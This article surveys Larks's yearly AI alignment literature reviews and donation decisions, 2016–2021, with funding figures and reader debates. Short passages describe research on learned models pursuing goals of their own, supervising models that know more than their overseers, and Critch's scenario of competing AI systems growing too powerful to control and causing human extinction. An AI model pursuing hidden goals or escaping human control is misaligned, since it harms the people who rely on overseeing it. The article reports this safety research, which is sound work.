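# Larks's 2021 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison

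## The reviews of 2016 to 2020: purpose and method

Every December from 2016 to 2021, a donor writing under the pen name Larks published a review of the year's research on risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Each edition covered work from December of the previous year to November. Larks described what the organisations in the field had produced, compared it with what they had spent, and ended with his decision about where to give. The reviews appeared on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Most of them also appeared on LessWrong, an older forum with many of the same readers.

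Much of the research concerned AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Larks regarded advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. He took that view as given in the reviews and did not weigh AI against other causes such as global health. He wrote for people who had already chosen the cause and wanted to know which group to fund.

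### Why a donor wanted a comparison

By 2016 donors could choose among several groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, did abstract mathematics on how reasoning agents should work, as a foundation for safe AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005, did technical work and also studied strategy and other existential risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group led by Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, studied dangers ranging from nuclear war to AI on a very low budget. AI Impacts, which was even smaller, worked on questions such as when machines might match human abilities.

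Larks found evaluations of single organisations but no comparisons between them. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, had reviewed MIRI and given it $500,000 without asking whether the money would do more elsewhere. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, had publicly explained why he gave to MIRI. But he could not properly donate to his own employer, so other donors could learn little from his choice about which of the two was better. Larks made the comparison himself, though he said he would have been even happier to see someone else do it. Two years later he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody else had done so.

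Larks modelled his reviews on the work of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities and recommends the most cost-effective, and of securities analysts, who study companies from the outside and advise investors which to buy. Much of his method came from securities analysis. He worked mainly from public information, which other people could check and which favoured his friends less than inside knowledge would. He asked charities to publish a short yearly statement of goals, results and accounts, much as listed companies do. Open Philanthropy had judged MIRI partly by the papers of its newest staff, reasoning that new money pays for new hires. Larks thought this could mislead, because a company can hide a failing core business behind a small, fast-growing division.

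### From papers to a donation

For each review, Larks began by gathering the year's papers and summarising those that seemed relevant, a judgement he admitted making by feel. He covered all the work of small groups that published a single report but only a sample of the papers from productive university centres, so the reviews understated the output of the busiest academics.

Next he assigned each paper to an organisation. Most papers had authors from several institutions, and he generally credited the first author's, since in most sciences the first author does most of the work. If an author belonged to both a university and a group working on existential risk, Larks credited the group. These rules made the totals manageable but produced some odd results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he thought was arguably the best paper of 2016, came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI,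 Stanford and Berkeley, so it counted for none of the charities he was comparing.

He then judged what each paper added. One that impressed him was *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. Garrabrant and colleagues treated degrees of belief in mathematical statements as market prices and required that no trader could exploit those prices without limit. Many properties of good reasoning followed from that one condition.

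Besides insight, Larks considered replaceability, meaning how likely it was that someone not motivated by AI risk would have produced the same research anyway. Makers of self-driving cars have their own reasons to prevent crashes, so a donation towards that work changes little, whereas hardly anyone outside MIRI would have written MIRI's papers. The two criteria could favour different organisations. In 2016 he was more confident that FHI's work would prove useful, because general AI might arrive by a route that made MIRI's programme irrelevant, such as adding layers to neural networks. But he thought MIRI's work was harder to replace, and more vital if MIRI's view was right. He also marked research down if it would make AI systems more capable as well as safer.

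As the last step before his decision, Larks compared each group's output with its budget. This showed how much research the average dollar had bought the previous year, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will buy. He therefore adjusted for whether the group could use more money, and from 2018 he also compared its reserves with its planned budget.

Larks judged the organisations without scoring them. In each edition from 2017 to 2020 he described his choice as a subjective weighing of productivity against resources, so a reader could follow his reasons and still rank the same organisations differently. In 2017 and 2018 he wrote that he had "failed to reduce charity selection to a science". GiveWell can count years of life saved and an analyst can count profits, but nobody can observe how far a theorem has lowered the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened.

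### Standing assumptions

Larks's prior convictions shaped the results of his reviews. He judged organisations rather than individual researchers because this kept organisations accountable. He later added that funders who look for brilliant individuals tend to overpay people who talk well and people they know socially, and that small donors have few practical ways to pay an individual researcher.

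He also relied on track record, although he knew this put new groups at a disadvantage. Larks thought charities should, like start-ups, first raise money from people who know them well and turn to the wider public once they have results to show. But track record could be misleading. In 2016 he criticized the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), in Cambridge, for publishing no research over several years. Its first employee replied a year later that no researcher had started there until autumn 2015, and that CSER had spent the years before raising money and planning.

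Larks judged organizations mainly by their papers and gave little weight to outreach. He could read a paper, but he could not tell whose efforts had made AI safety more respectable, and he believed that progress depended on persuading AI researchers through good technical work. In 2017 MIRI told him that some of its main achievements that year were results posted on its online research forum. He declined to count them until MIRI wrote them up as papers, and conceded that a reader who did count them would find MIRI much more productive than he had.

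Larks preferred technical papers to strategy papers, which consider how AI might develop and what should be done about it, because theorems build on one another, while a new overview often just replaces an old one. He also suspected that people in the field would write strategy pieces anyway, and by 2018 few of them still changed his mind. But technical work needs a direction, and choosing one is a strategic question. Larks's own comparison of MIRI with FHI depended on a guess about how general AI would arrive, and better strategy research would have improved that guess and every donation based on it. He partly allowed for this by exempting studies of which technical approach is more promising. Alex Flint, who had reviewed drafts of the early editions, agreed that most strategy writing taught him little, but he considered some early pieces by Bostrom and by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky,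 extremely useful. If Flint is right, good strategy work is rare and hard to do, but that is no reason to value it less.

His most contentious assumption was that policy outreach to the general public probably does harm. He argued that governments make technical policy by consulting experts and hearing lobbyists, so nothing useful will pass until leading machine learning researchers agree it is needed. Campaigning for regulation before then would look like ignorant opposition to technology and would set researchers against the people worried about safety, as had happened with climate change. Researchers who resented safety law would be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily, and the law itself might not work. Nuclear power was the only field he could think of where scientists had accepted strict safety rules, and many of the first people to worry about it had been scientists.

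A commenter on the 2016 edition pointed out that this kind of caution makes sense for someone who thinks the field is already close to succeeding, but that someone who expects failure by default should accept more risk for a chance of a better outcome. Such a person may also think success is impossible unless much of the public understands the problem.

Larks claimed that no *useful* policy would pass without consensus, and events since 2021 have gone partly against him. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and the European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024, while prominent researchers still disagreed in public about whether AI threatens human survival. How much these measures reduce the risk is still disputed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined the public warnings, which brought the case closer to his nuclear exception. The division he feared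 also occurred in 2024, when a California safety bill, SB 1047, publicly divided AI researchers before the governor vetoed it.

### Where Larks gave

Larks wrote his donation decisions in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places in the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. The decoded decisions are as follows.

| Edition | Planned donations |
|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more to MIRI; a smaller gift to GCRI |
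| 2017 | MIRI and GCRI; a much smaller gift to AI Impacts |
| 2018 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and GCRI; rewards to individual researchers for work already done |
| 2019 | CHAI, GCRI, Ought and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) |
| 2020 | CHAI and the LTFF; probably the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) |

In 2017 Larks left FHI, one of the two organisations he had rated highest a year earlier, out of his analysis at its request. He mentioned two of its papers and called its publication list impressive, but gave no opinion on whether to donate to it, except that it would otherwise have been a strong candidate. He also credited organisations only for work from the twelve months under review. Open Philanthropy had just awarded MIRI $3.75 million, largely because of *Logical Induction*, but Larks did not count that paper again because he had already credited it in 2016.

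The 2018 edition covered more groups, again including FHI, and opened with a long statement of method. In the same edition, Larks broke with MIRI, which had announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it saw a specific reason to release them. He saw a case for this policy, since some safety research might help people build dangerous systems, and donors who insist on publication would be paying researchers to reveal it. But a group would also publish little if it had found nothing or enjoyed having secrets. He considered whether large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this. He had given to MIRI for many years, but wrote that he could no longer do so in good faith.

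Part of the money went instead to CHAI, which Larks now reviewed in detail for the first time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had founded it at Berkeley in 2016. Larks admired FHI's research as much as before, but FHI had to raise the whole cost of a researcher's contract before hiring, so each donation bought less. He continued to support GCRI because its output compared well with CSER's on a far smaller budget.

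In 2019 Larks moved the statement of method to the back and tagged each paper by subject, so that readers could search by topic as well as by organisation. He also gave for the first time to a grantmaker, a fund or foundation that chooses projects on behalf of donors. This was the LTFF, a part of EA Funds that supports work on long-term risks, including many individual AI safety researchers. A year earlier he had declined to give through another institute's grant programme because he preferred to judge the recipients himself. He now reasoned that many of the best large organisations were well funded, while the LTFF could support small projects that he had no way of finding. He objected when it gave to established charities, which donors could assess without its help. He also gave to Ought, a nonprofit, because it was one of the few places where a small donor could directly fund technical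 safety work. GCRI's output had fallen in the year it meant to expand, but he gave to it once more in case the timing was to blame.

By 2020 he thought a growing share of the best research came from places where a small donor's money would make little difference, and he gave FHI and the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI as examples. GCRI was no longer on the list. He liked BERI because it supports university research groups from outside, which could strengthen academic work while keeping it on topic.

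### How readers responded

On LessWrong, one reader of the *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* wrote that it addressed exactly the problem they had been debating, and another said its bibliography would be useful not only to donors but also to people who wanted an overview of MIRI's and FHI's papers. A year later, a commenter on the EA Forum noted that the post was tied for the most upvotes in the forum's history. Some readers of the 2020 edition said they used it to decide where to donate. One leaned further towards the LTFF, and another used it to assess several organisations quickly when a donation-matching offer opened.

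Rohin Shah, who was then finishing his time at CHAI, summarised new research in his *Alignment Newsletter*, so he was better placed than most to judge the reviews' coverage. He called the 2020 review a "stark demonstration" of how much work his newsletter had missed, especially outside technical alignment, and recommended it to anyone thinking of donating in the field.

Flint wrote the most searching response to that edition. He admired Larks for drawing conclusions from a year of research, which he considered much harder than summarising it, and he broadly agreed about policy and strategy writing. He disagreed with what Larks called the research flywheel, a model of how the field would succeed. In this model, researchers identify interesting problems, which attracts newcomers. They solve some of the problems, which brings prestige and attracts more people, and the cycle repeats. Flint called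 this "completely wrong". He argued that most people find it hard to ignore noise, so a growing field, like a growing company or body of software, by default becomes a worse place for deep work. He accepted that the field had to grow, but wanted it to aim for depth and treat growth as an unfortunate by-product. He also conceded that depth is very hard to recognise, even years afterwards. This makes it difficult for a donor to use as a standard when choosing between charities in December.

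A reader named Linda replied that noise does less damage than Flint feared, because researchers don't have to read it, and that the pressure to publish constantly is what keeps academics from deep work. Flint then narrowed his objection, saying he was glad to help anyone who sincerely wanted to contribute and distrusted only growth that came from incentives such as prestige.

Flint found it both heartening and distressing that, as Larks observed, much of the best research already had all the money it could use. He wrote that after twenty years of work, the field had neither solved alignment nor found a way to turn large sums of money into a solution.

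## The December 2021 review: coverage, judgements and conclusion

Larks posted his sixth review on 23 December 2021. It was so long that he advised against reading it from start to finish. He hoped that someone who had ignored the field all year could look up the groups that interested them and learn enough to choose where to donate without interviewing the researchers in person.

### How the post was organised

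Sections on 23 research organisations made up most of the post. A typical section gave a short history of the group and any news of staff joining or leaving, described the year's papers in a paragraph each, and ended with the group's finances. Papers from elsewhere had their own section. Larks then covered eight funders and support groups, including the LTFF, Open Philanthropy, BERI and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Notes on method, mostly carried over from earlier years, came before the conclusion.

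Larks tagged the papers by subject, using 21 tags that included Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), Policy and Fiction. He chose the tags informally and told readers to search for more than one. He also sent draft sections to at least 22 organisations for comment. He generally did not check the proofs in the papers, and he trusted researchers to have reported their experiments honestly. His verdicts were therefore about whether an idea was new and important, and did not confirm that a result was correct.

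Sorting the field by organisation caused some omissions. A reader asked why neither this edition nor the previous one had mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis it can represent. In *All of Larks's Comments + Replies*, Larks explained that he had prioritised posts from named organisations. The infra-Bayesianism posts listed no affiliation, none of the organisations Larks had contacted had mentioned them, and they did not rank high in readers' votes. Vanessa Kosoy, who had worked on the theory, pointed out that MIRI had named it among its most interesting public work of 2020. Larks agreed that it seemed to belong under MIRI and said he might add it if he had time.

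### Conflicts of interest

Larks had long held strict views on conflicts of interest and had criticised others for being lax. He had few conflicts until 2021, when he acquired so many that he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation in the review. He could not list them all because of another ethical obligation, which he did not describe.

One commenter objected that if everything counts as a conflict, nothing does. They suggested that Larks group the organisations by whether he had no conflict, a mild one, or a moderate or strong one. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and said he had done essentially that in an earlier draft. But his other obligation made it difficult to reveal even that he had a conflict with a particular organisation. In *Larks's Quick takes* in August 2022, he gave his conflicts as one reason for ending the series.

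The warning was candid, but it gave readers no way to tell which judgements to discount. Although they could check his account of a paper by reading the paper, they could not check his remarks about people, such as his comment that the staff he knew at Redwood Research, a new alignment group in Berkeley, were "pretty talented".

### Five papers he rated highest

Larks called five of the year's papers excellent. Two were theoretical, one examined the internals of a working neural network, one proposed a programme of experiments, and one was about competition law.

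*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, describes a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator while it is already acting, with no prior training period. The program keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator what to do. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each, the program takes the first action with probability 50%, takes the second with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator in the remaining 20% of cases. It asks often at first, when the models' predictions differ widely, and less often as evidence rules models out.

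This rule guards against a model that predicts the demonstrator well for a while and then predicts something disastrous. If an accurate model is also in the set, the bad model cannot make the disaster more likely than the accurate one would. Larks liked these limits on harm, but he was not convinced that the set would contain an accurate model from the start, as the proof requires. He also wondered whether the learning might be very slow. He complained that the paper never used the term "mesa-optimisers" (learned models that pursue goals of their own), although a blog post made clear that its purpose was to deal with them. He guessed that peer reviewers might be the reason and considered the omission a good example of the problems of academic research.

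Garrabrant, whose work on logical induction Larks had admired in 2016, wrote *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*. The standard way to infer causes from statistics, which Judea Pearl developed, uses graphs with arrows between variables the researcher has already chosen. Given only two correlated yes-or-no variables, X and Y, it cannot determine which came first. Garrabrant also considers variables that can be built from these, such as whether X and Y differ. Suppose they differ nine times in ten whatever the value of X, but the rate changes with the value of Y. X and the difference are then independent, and together they determine Y, so Garrabrant places X before Y. More generally, he breaks a set of possibilities into independent factors and puts one variable before another if it depends on only some of the factors that the other depends on. Larks thought the definition was neat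 in itself and hoped it would let people infer causes without needing a graph, which he said felt "a bit like cheating".

In *Curve Circuits*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied the part of an image-recognition network that detects curves, which has more than 50,000 parameters. They worked out what individual neurons and families of neurons responded to, described the network's method in English sentences, and used that description to rebuild the curve detector, more or less successfully. The rebuild tested their explanation, because a plausible but wrong one would probably not have produced a working copy. Larks had not expected a neural network to be so explicable, though he wondered whether vision was an unusually easy case. A researcher replied that their team had released its first paper on language models the day before, and that the team could interpret some attention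 heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, but not quite individual neurons.

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy proposed that researchers try to get language models to apply more of what they have learned, without making the models more powerful. A model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 may know enough to solve many useful problems but not be disposed to use that knowledge. In one version of the proposal, which Cotra called sandwiching, laypeople train a model to help them perform a task as well as experts do. This imitates a future in which people must supervise systems that know more than they do, except that experts, who take no part in the training, can check the results afterwards. Larks admitted that the idea sounded bad when summarized in one sentence, presumably because making models more useful can look like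 ordinary commercial development. He rated it highly because it might serve as practice for the larger alignment problem.

The fifth paper, *AI & Antitrust* by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examined whether proposals for cooperation between AI companies would be legal under European Union competition law. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other firm that came close to building general AI. Hua and Belfield found that this promise could violate Article 101(1), the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition, especially if the companies were market leaders and the race to build general AI was nearly over. OpenAI had made the promise unilaterally, which only partly reduced the problem.

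Hua and Belfield reached an optimistic conclusion, but Larks found their specific arguments discouraging. He doubted that a company could persuade a hostile regulator to accept speculative benefits as a justification for collusion. The other options he listed were avoiding the EU, relying on slow enforcement, and lobbying for weaker antitrust law. A LessWrong commenter called these "terrible options". One of the paper's authors replied on the EA Forum that their next paper would find slow enforcement a plausible escape in some scenarios but not in others, and that a later one would argue against weakening the law. Larks generally learned little from policy and strategy writing, but this paper may have impressed him because it tested a specific promise against a specific rule and found a problem that people in the field could act on.

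Few of these papers came from organisations that were good places to donate. Larks credited them to FHI, MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and CSER. Oxford University had barred FHI from fundraising, MIRI was not fundraising because it had strong reserves, and OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had other sources of money. That left CSER as the only ordinary option for small donors, and Larks thought many of its researchers were not really focused on the long-term future.

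### Critch's failure scenarios

Larks was much less persuaded by Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Critch, a CHAI researcher who had founded BERI, described futures in which many AI systems each do roughly what their owners want, but competition forces them to sacrifice that alignment. AI companies become enormously profitable and then too powerful to control, and humanity dies out.

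Larks could not see how the story got from prosperity to extinction. In standard microeconomics, competition that forces every firm to be as efficient as possible is very good for consumers, because it drives prices down to costs. A firm under that pressure could not afford to fortify its premises, which would add expense without adding sales. It would also be foolish to antagonise humanity, which the AI companies' products would have made extremely rich. The best version of the argument Larks could construct was that the firms exploit insecure property rights, taking or damaging things they have not paid for, in which case the remedy would resemble a carbon tax.

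Larks's objection identifies a missing step in Critch's account, but it depends on people remaining rich enough to be worth serving and secure enough to keep what they own, and competition alone does not guarantee either. If AI firms traded mostly with one another and human labour lost its value, markets could be efficient and still leave most people with little to spend. Larks concedes part of this in his suggestion about property rights. The remaining disagreement is about whether governments could still enforce those rights against the firms.

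### Reserves and runway

Larks used runway, the time an organisation could operate on its reserves, as a rough measure of how urgently it needed money:

runway in years = (cash + pledged grants) ÷ next year's planned budget

AI Impacts had about $340,000 and planned to spend about $650,000 in 2022, so its money would last about 0.5 years. CHAI had about $11 million and planned to spend about $1.75 million, which gives about 6.3 years. Larks printed 6.2, probably because he used unrounded figures.

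Larks was sceptical of charities that sought donations to build reserves of much more than 18 months. Money in the bank could be doing good now, at that charity or another, and future donations can pay for future work. A charity with a year's reserves in December will also have whatever it raises that month, which gives it a margin before the next winter's appeal. He also worried that a charity with large reserves can "go rogue", since it no longer has to convince donors of its value. He acknowledged the counterargument that charities are expensive to create and close, and that donors' whims might accidentally destroy a good one.

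He called the calculation very naive and the results only suggestive. One difficulty is that it divides reserves by the charity's own planned spending. AI Impacts had spent only $240,000 in 2021 and hoped to more than double its previous peak spending. At its 2021 rate, its reserves would have lasted about 1.4 years, so its need for funding looked urgent largely because it planned to grow. CHAI's spending in 2021 had fallen well below plan because of the pandemic, and Larks estimated that its reserves would last closer to five years if it grew.

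For some groups the figure was almost meaningless. The Global Priorities Institute, a philosophy and economics centre at Oxford, had to secure several years' pay for each employee, so it could hold a large sum and still be unable to hire. CSER depended on grants with different end dates. Rethink Priorities, a research consultancy, had more than $5 million but reported only 16 months of runway, because it could not use restricted donations for its running costs.

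### Asking the organisations

In 2021, Larks for the first time asked each organisation he contacted which other organisation it would be most excited to see funded. The organisations could draw on knowledge of people and research plans that an outsider lacked.

The LTFF won by a wide margin, followed by the general sentiment that Larks should fund something that seemed underfunded. Larks considered the margin significant evidence in the LTFF's favour, though he warned that the method helps organisations that are well known and socially central, as the LTFF was. One of its managers, Oliver Habryka, also led Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong and one of the groups under review. Some respondents may have hoped for LTFF grants, but Larks thought each could expect too small a share for this to matter much. He did not publish how many organisations he had asked or how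 many had answered. Some declined to name anyone, and he regretted not telling them in advance that he would report the answers only in aggregate.

### The donation to the LTFF

Larks gave to the LTFF, and BERI would probably have been his second choice. He stressed that, because of his conflicts of interest, nobody should treat this as a recommendation.

He reached the decision largely by elimination. Much of the best research now came from companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, a start-up that former OpenAI staff had founded that year. Many nonprofits already had the money for their current plans. Others did not disclose enough for him to evaluate them. FHI, which was under a fundraising ban for reasons Larks did not know, shared no financial information during the ban. MIRI still kept most of its work private. It had announced in December 2020 that the research programmes it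 began in 2017 had disappointed and that it was winding them down. Larks had given it little credit for this work because it was secret, so the news barely changed his opinion.

He valued the LTFF mainly for its support of individual safety researchers. He wanted it to have more money than it needed, so that skilled people could feel confident of making a career on its grants. He estimated that 85% of the money it granted in 2021 went to projects he would have funded himself. He had also seen applications that the LTFF narrowly rejected in its May round, and he would have been happy to fund some of them. This was especially relevant to new donors, because their money would go to projects like these if it allowed the LTFF to accept more.

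The LTFF's public reporting was much worse. Larks had forgiven earlier mistakes because volunteers ran the fund, but its managers could now take pay and had promised better disclosure. On 20 December 2021 its website listed no grant round after April, although he understood there had been two more. A total labelled "to date" was about eight months old and left out 55 grants worth around $3.5 million. He found no mention of the several temporary managers who had worked there that year. The LTFF had also begun to let people apply anonymously. He understood why applicants would want this but thought it weakened oversight by donors. He believed donors had much less accurate information about the fund than in previous years.

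Larks donated anyway because the information the LTFF had shown him privately was adequate. This was hard to reconcile with his method, which relied mainly on public information. Other donors could not inspect the evidence that had reassured him, and he had told them he might have a conflict of interest with any of the groups he reviewed.

BERI was easier to assess from outside. It hires engineers and assistants for university research groups and handles other tasks that university rules make difficult. BERI chose which groups to help but rarely refused a particular request. Larks therefore advised against giving to it unless a donor liked the groups it had chosen. BERI had about 1.2 years of runway and was seeking donations from the public.

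### The request for a ranking

One commenter asked Larks to rank the organisations, or at least to identify those that were worth funding or did more good than harm. They also wished he had named the research organisation he would have chosen if the LTFF, BERI and similar groups had not been options. That answer could have guided larger funders and the LTFF itself, whereas giving to a grantmaker mostly leaves the choice of organisation to the grantmaker.

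The commenter suggested using a small web application that Sempere had introduced a month earlier in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (2021). Users judge how many times more valuable one item is than another, pair by pair, and the application turns their answers into a score for every item. The commenter estimated that scoring the 23 research organisations would take up to about 84 comparisons and admitted this could be a slog.

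A trial the following spring showed how uncertain such scores can be. Six researchers each spent one to two hours using the tool to value 15 research documents, as described in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022). Their answers varied greatly, and the same person was inconsistent when similar comparisons took a different form. A ranking would have made Larks's opinions easier to use and to criticise, but readers would have had little reason to trust small differences between the scores.

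### Whether Elicit was alignment research

Another commenter questioned whether Ought still worked on alignment. Larks had donated to Ought in 2019, when it was testing whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into small pieces, an idea associated with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Ought had since moved to building Elicit, an AI research assistant that helps people search and summarise scientific papers.

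Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of Ought's founders, gave two reasons for counting Elicit as alignment work. First, Elicit was a practical test of dividing a task into steps that people understand, instead of training an AI system on the whole task from end to end. For a scientific question, Elicit might suggest narrower questions, find relevant papers, answer each question from the abstracts and combine the answers. Stuhlmüller thought this approach might be a safer way to build powerful systems, provided it could perform as well as end-to-end training. Second, he argued that AI will naturally become good at goals that are easy to measure, such as winning clicks, so someone has to make it equally useful for work where success is harder to measure, including AI policy and alignment research. In April 2022 Ought restated the first argument, saying that it supervised the process of reasoning instead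 of only the outcome.

A commenter from outside Ought added that in engineering, many frightening conceptual problems never arise in practice, while some ideas that look sound on paper don't work. Building a real tool could show which alignment problems researchers were exaggerating and which they were missing.

Stuhlmüller's argument about decomposition gives Elicit a clear link to alignment, but it depends on an approach that might not keep up with its rival. The argument about usefulness could justify almost any good research tool. It also does poorly on Larks's replaceability test, because companies have their own reasons to build research assistants. The one Ought paper Larks reviewed that year measured how well language models could classify text for real users, and he tagged it Capabilities.

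### Funding outside the Bay Area

Larks had a mild preference for projects outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field is based. He considered the area extremely expensive and politically and socially dysfunctional, and thought some funders favoured it simply because they were there. He also disliked having so much of the field in one place.

Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, replied that several years of results offered better evidence than these general arguments. He suggested comparing similar organisations in the two main centres, such as OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind in London, or CHAI with researchers at Oxford and DeepMind. Enough people had worked in both places to make the comparison informative, even though they weren't randomly assigned. He added that the Bay Area had by far the world's best record of producing technology companies.

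Larks doubted that such a small and messy sample could settle the question. He also thought location told a donor little about an established group, since most of the review already examined what each group had produced. Location could help only with qualities that donors cannot observe directly, and there would be no data on those to compare. He believed he had in fact supported Bay Area organisations more often than others, and his published choices support this, since MIRI, CHAI, AI Impacts, Ought and BERI all had roots there. Evans agreed with most of this and narrowed his question to new organisations, which have no output to judge. He asked how much better or worse Larks would expect one to be if it started in the Bay Area.

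## How the field grew: the reviews' figures and later counts

Larks gave 23 research organisations their own sections in 2021, compared with 11 in the first edition. Several organisations in the 2021 edition were too new to have much of a track record. Larks asked many of the same groups about their finances every December, so the reviews contain one of the few continuous records of what the field spent.

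### Organisations and their budgets

The figures of 11 and 23 include every research organisation with its own heading, however short the section. They leave out funders, support groups such as BERI, and general sections on other research. The same rule gives 6 organisations for 2017, 17 for 2018 and 18 for 2020.

The counts partly reflect how much time Larks had. The count dropped in 2017, when he wrote that his day job had dramatically reduced the time he could spend on the review. That year he left out the sections on OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, an outreach group in Boston, although both were still active. In 2018 he read more widely and added groups such as Google Brain, which had existed for years.

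They also give every organisation equal weight. In 2020 MIRI spent $7.5 million, while AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run programme for people new to research, spent $11,162. Two other organisations with sections that year, the Median Group and a programme at UCLA's law school, listed no relevant research for 2020 on their websites.

Spending is a better guide to size. Four organisations appear in every edition and gave Larks figures for most years.

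| Year | MIRI | GCRI | CSER | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.75m | $170,000 | none given | none given |
| 2017 | $1.9m | $117,000 | £750,000 | $60,000 |
| 2018 | $3.75m | $140,000 | £789,000 | $90,000 |
| 2019 | $6.05m | $250,000 | £801,000 | $315,000 |
| 2020 | $7.5m | $300,000 | £854,000 | $300,000 |

The 2017 entries for CSER and AI Impacts are annual budgets, and CSER's later figures are for financial years ending in the year shown. The table uses the corrected figure where Larks published an estimate one December and corrected it the next.

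MIRI's spending more than quadrupled in four years, growing about 44% a year. Much of that growth came after it stopped publishing most of its results, so readers could not tell whether its research had also grown. In 2020 it spent some of the money on places outside Berkeley where staff could live and work together during the pandemic.

GCRI's spending fell in 2017 because its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security ended. In 2018 Baum was its only full-time researcher. A donation of $250,000 that December helped it grow again, and in 2021 it spent $415,000. AI Impacts grew fivefold between 2017 and 2019, then shrank to $240,000 in 2021. CSER grew by only 14% in three years.

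Larks thought very small organisations were often productive because their founders worked hard for little pay and had nobody to coordinate with, and that they lost these advantages as they hired. So he did not assume that a group with twice the money would do twice the work. In 2019 GCRI took on a second full-time employee and published less, which fits this theory. But GCRI attributed the drop to the timing of publications and a decision to put quality before quantity, and one year's papers are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

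Ten research organisations gave Larks figures for 2020. Together they spent about $14 million, and MIRI accounted for roughly half. That total leaves out FHI, CSET and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, so it is far below what the whole field spent.

### Plans and actual spending

Larks also recorded what each organisation intended to spend the following year. Comparing the 2019 and 2020 editions shows how reliable those plans were.

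| Organisation | Planned for 2020 | Spent in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6.8m | $7.5m |
| Ought | $2.5m | $1.2m |
| CHAI | $2.15m | $1.65m |
| AI Impacts | $325,000 | $300,000 |
| GCRI | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| CSER (2019–20) | £1.1m | £854,000 |
| Global Priorities Institute (2019–20) | £1.4m | £850,000 |

The pandemic explains much, but not all, of the underspending. Ought hired more slowly than it had expected and ended its experiments with human participants. Its December 2019 reserves would have lasted about 0.7 years at the planned rate of spending and 1.5 years at the actual rate, so a donor who relied on the plan would have thought Ought's need about twice as urgent as it was.

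Spending also differed from plans before the pandemic. In 2017 MIRI aimed to spend $3.5 million in 2019. A year later it raised that estimate to $4.8 million, and it ended up spending just over $6 million. GCRI hoped in 2018 for a budget of about $500,000 a year but spent half that in 2019.

### Grants in 2021

By 2021 a few large funders supplied most of the charitable money. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $68.5 million in AI grants that year, compared with about $19 million in 2020. Most of the increase came from $47 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that advises the US government on new technologies. Larks considered CSET's work mainly relevant to near-term AI issues. Without CSET, Open Philanthropy's 2021 total was about $21.5 million, slightly more than its total for all AI work in 2020.

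Another $12 million went to CHAI, which left less than $10 million for everyone else. This grant could cover almost seven years of CHAI's spending at the rate it planned for 2022. Large grants like this make yearly totals jump without a matching change in the amount of research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had listed only four AI grants, but one of them was $55 million to CSET.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and CSER. It gave away about $19.4 million in 2021, and Larks classed $13.8 million of that as AI-related. When he wrote the 2020 edition, the fund had published one round, which gave about $1.8 million, and he classed $1.2 million of that as AI-related.

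The LTFF granted about $4.96 million in 2021, more than three times its 2020 total of $1.5 million. Larks judged about two-thirds of the money relevant to AI in each year. At the end of 2017, its first year, the LTFF had made one small AI grant and still held 96% of its money.

By these estimates, the three funders gave about $86 million to AI work in 2021, without adjusting for grants that passed from one fund to another. The total depends on Larks's judgement of what counted as AI work, and funding for AI work did not always lead to safety research. Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship, for example, funded doctoral students. When Larks checked the 2018 class's publications two years later, more than half of the students had published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019 or 2020, and only one had co-authored a paper he considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy told him that the fellowship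 was partly meant to build a community.

### New organisations and independent researchers

Several of the new organisations of 2021 began when people left older ones. Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which builds large AI models and studies their safety. Paul Christiano also left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that began with theoretical work on alignment. OpenAI lost some of its best-known safety researchers, but they stayed in the field, so the review's two new sections on Anthropic and ARC partly reflected existing researchers changing employers. Redwood, which ran alignment experiments on language models, was more clearly an addition to the field.

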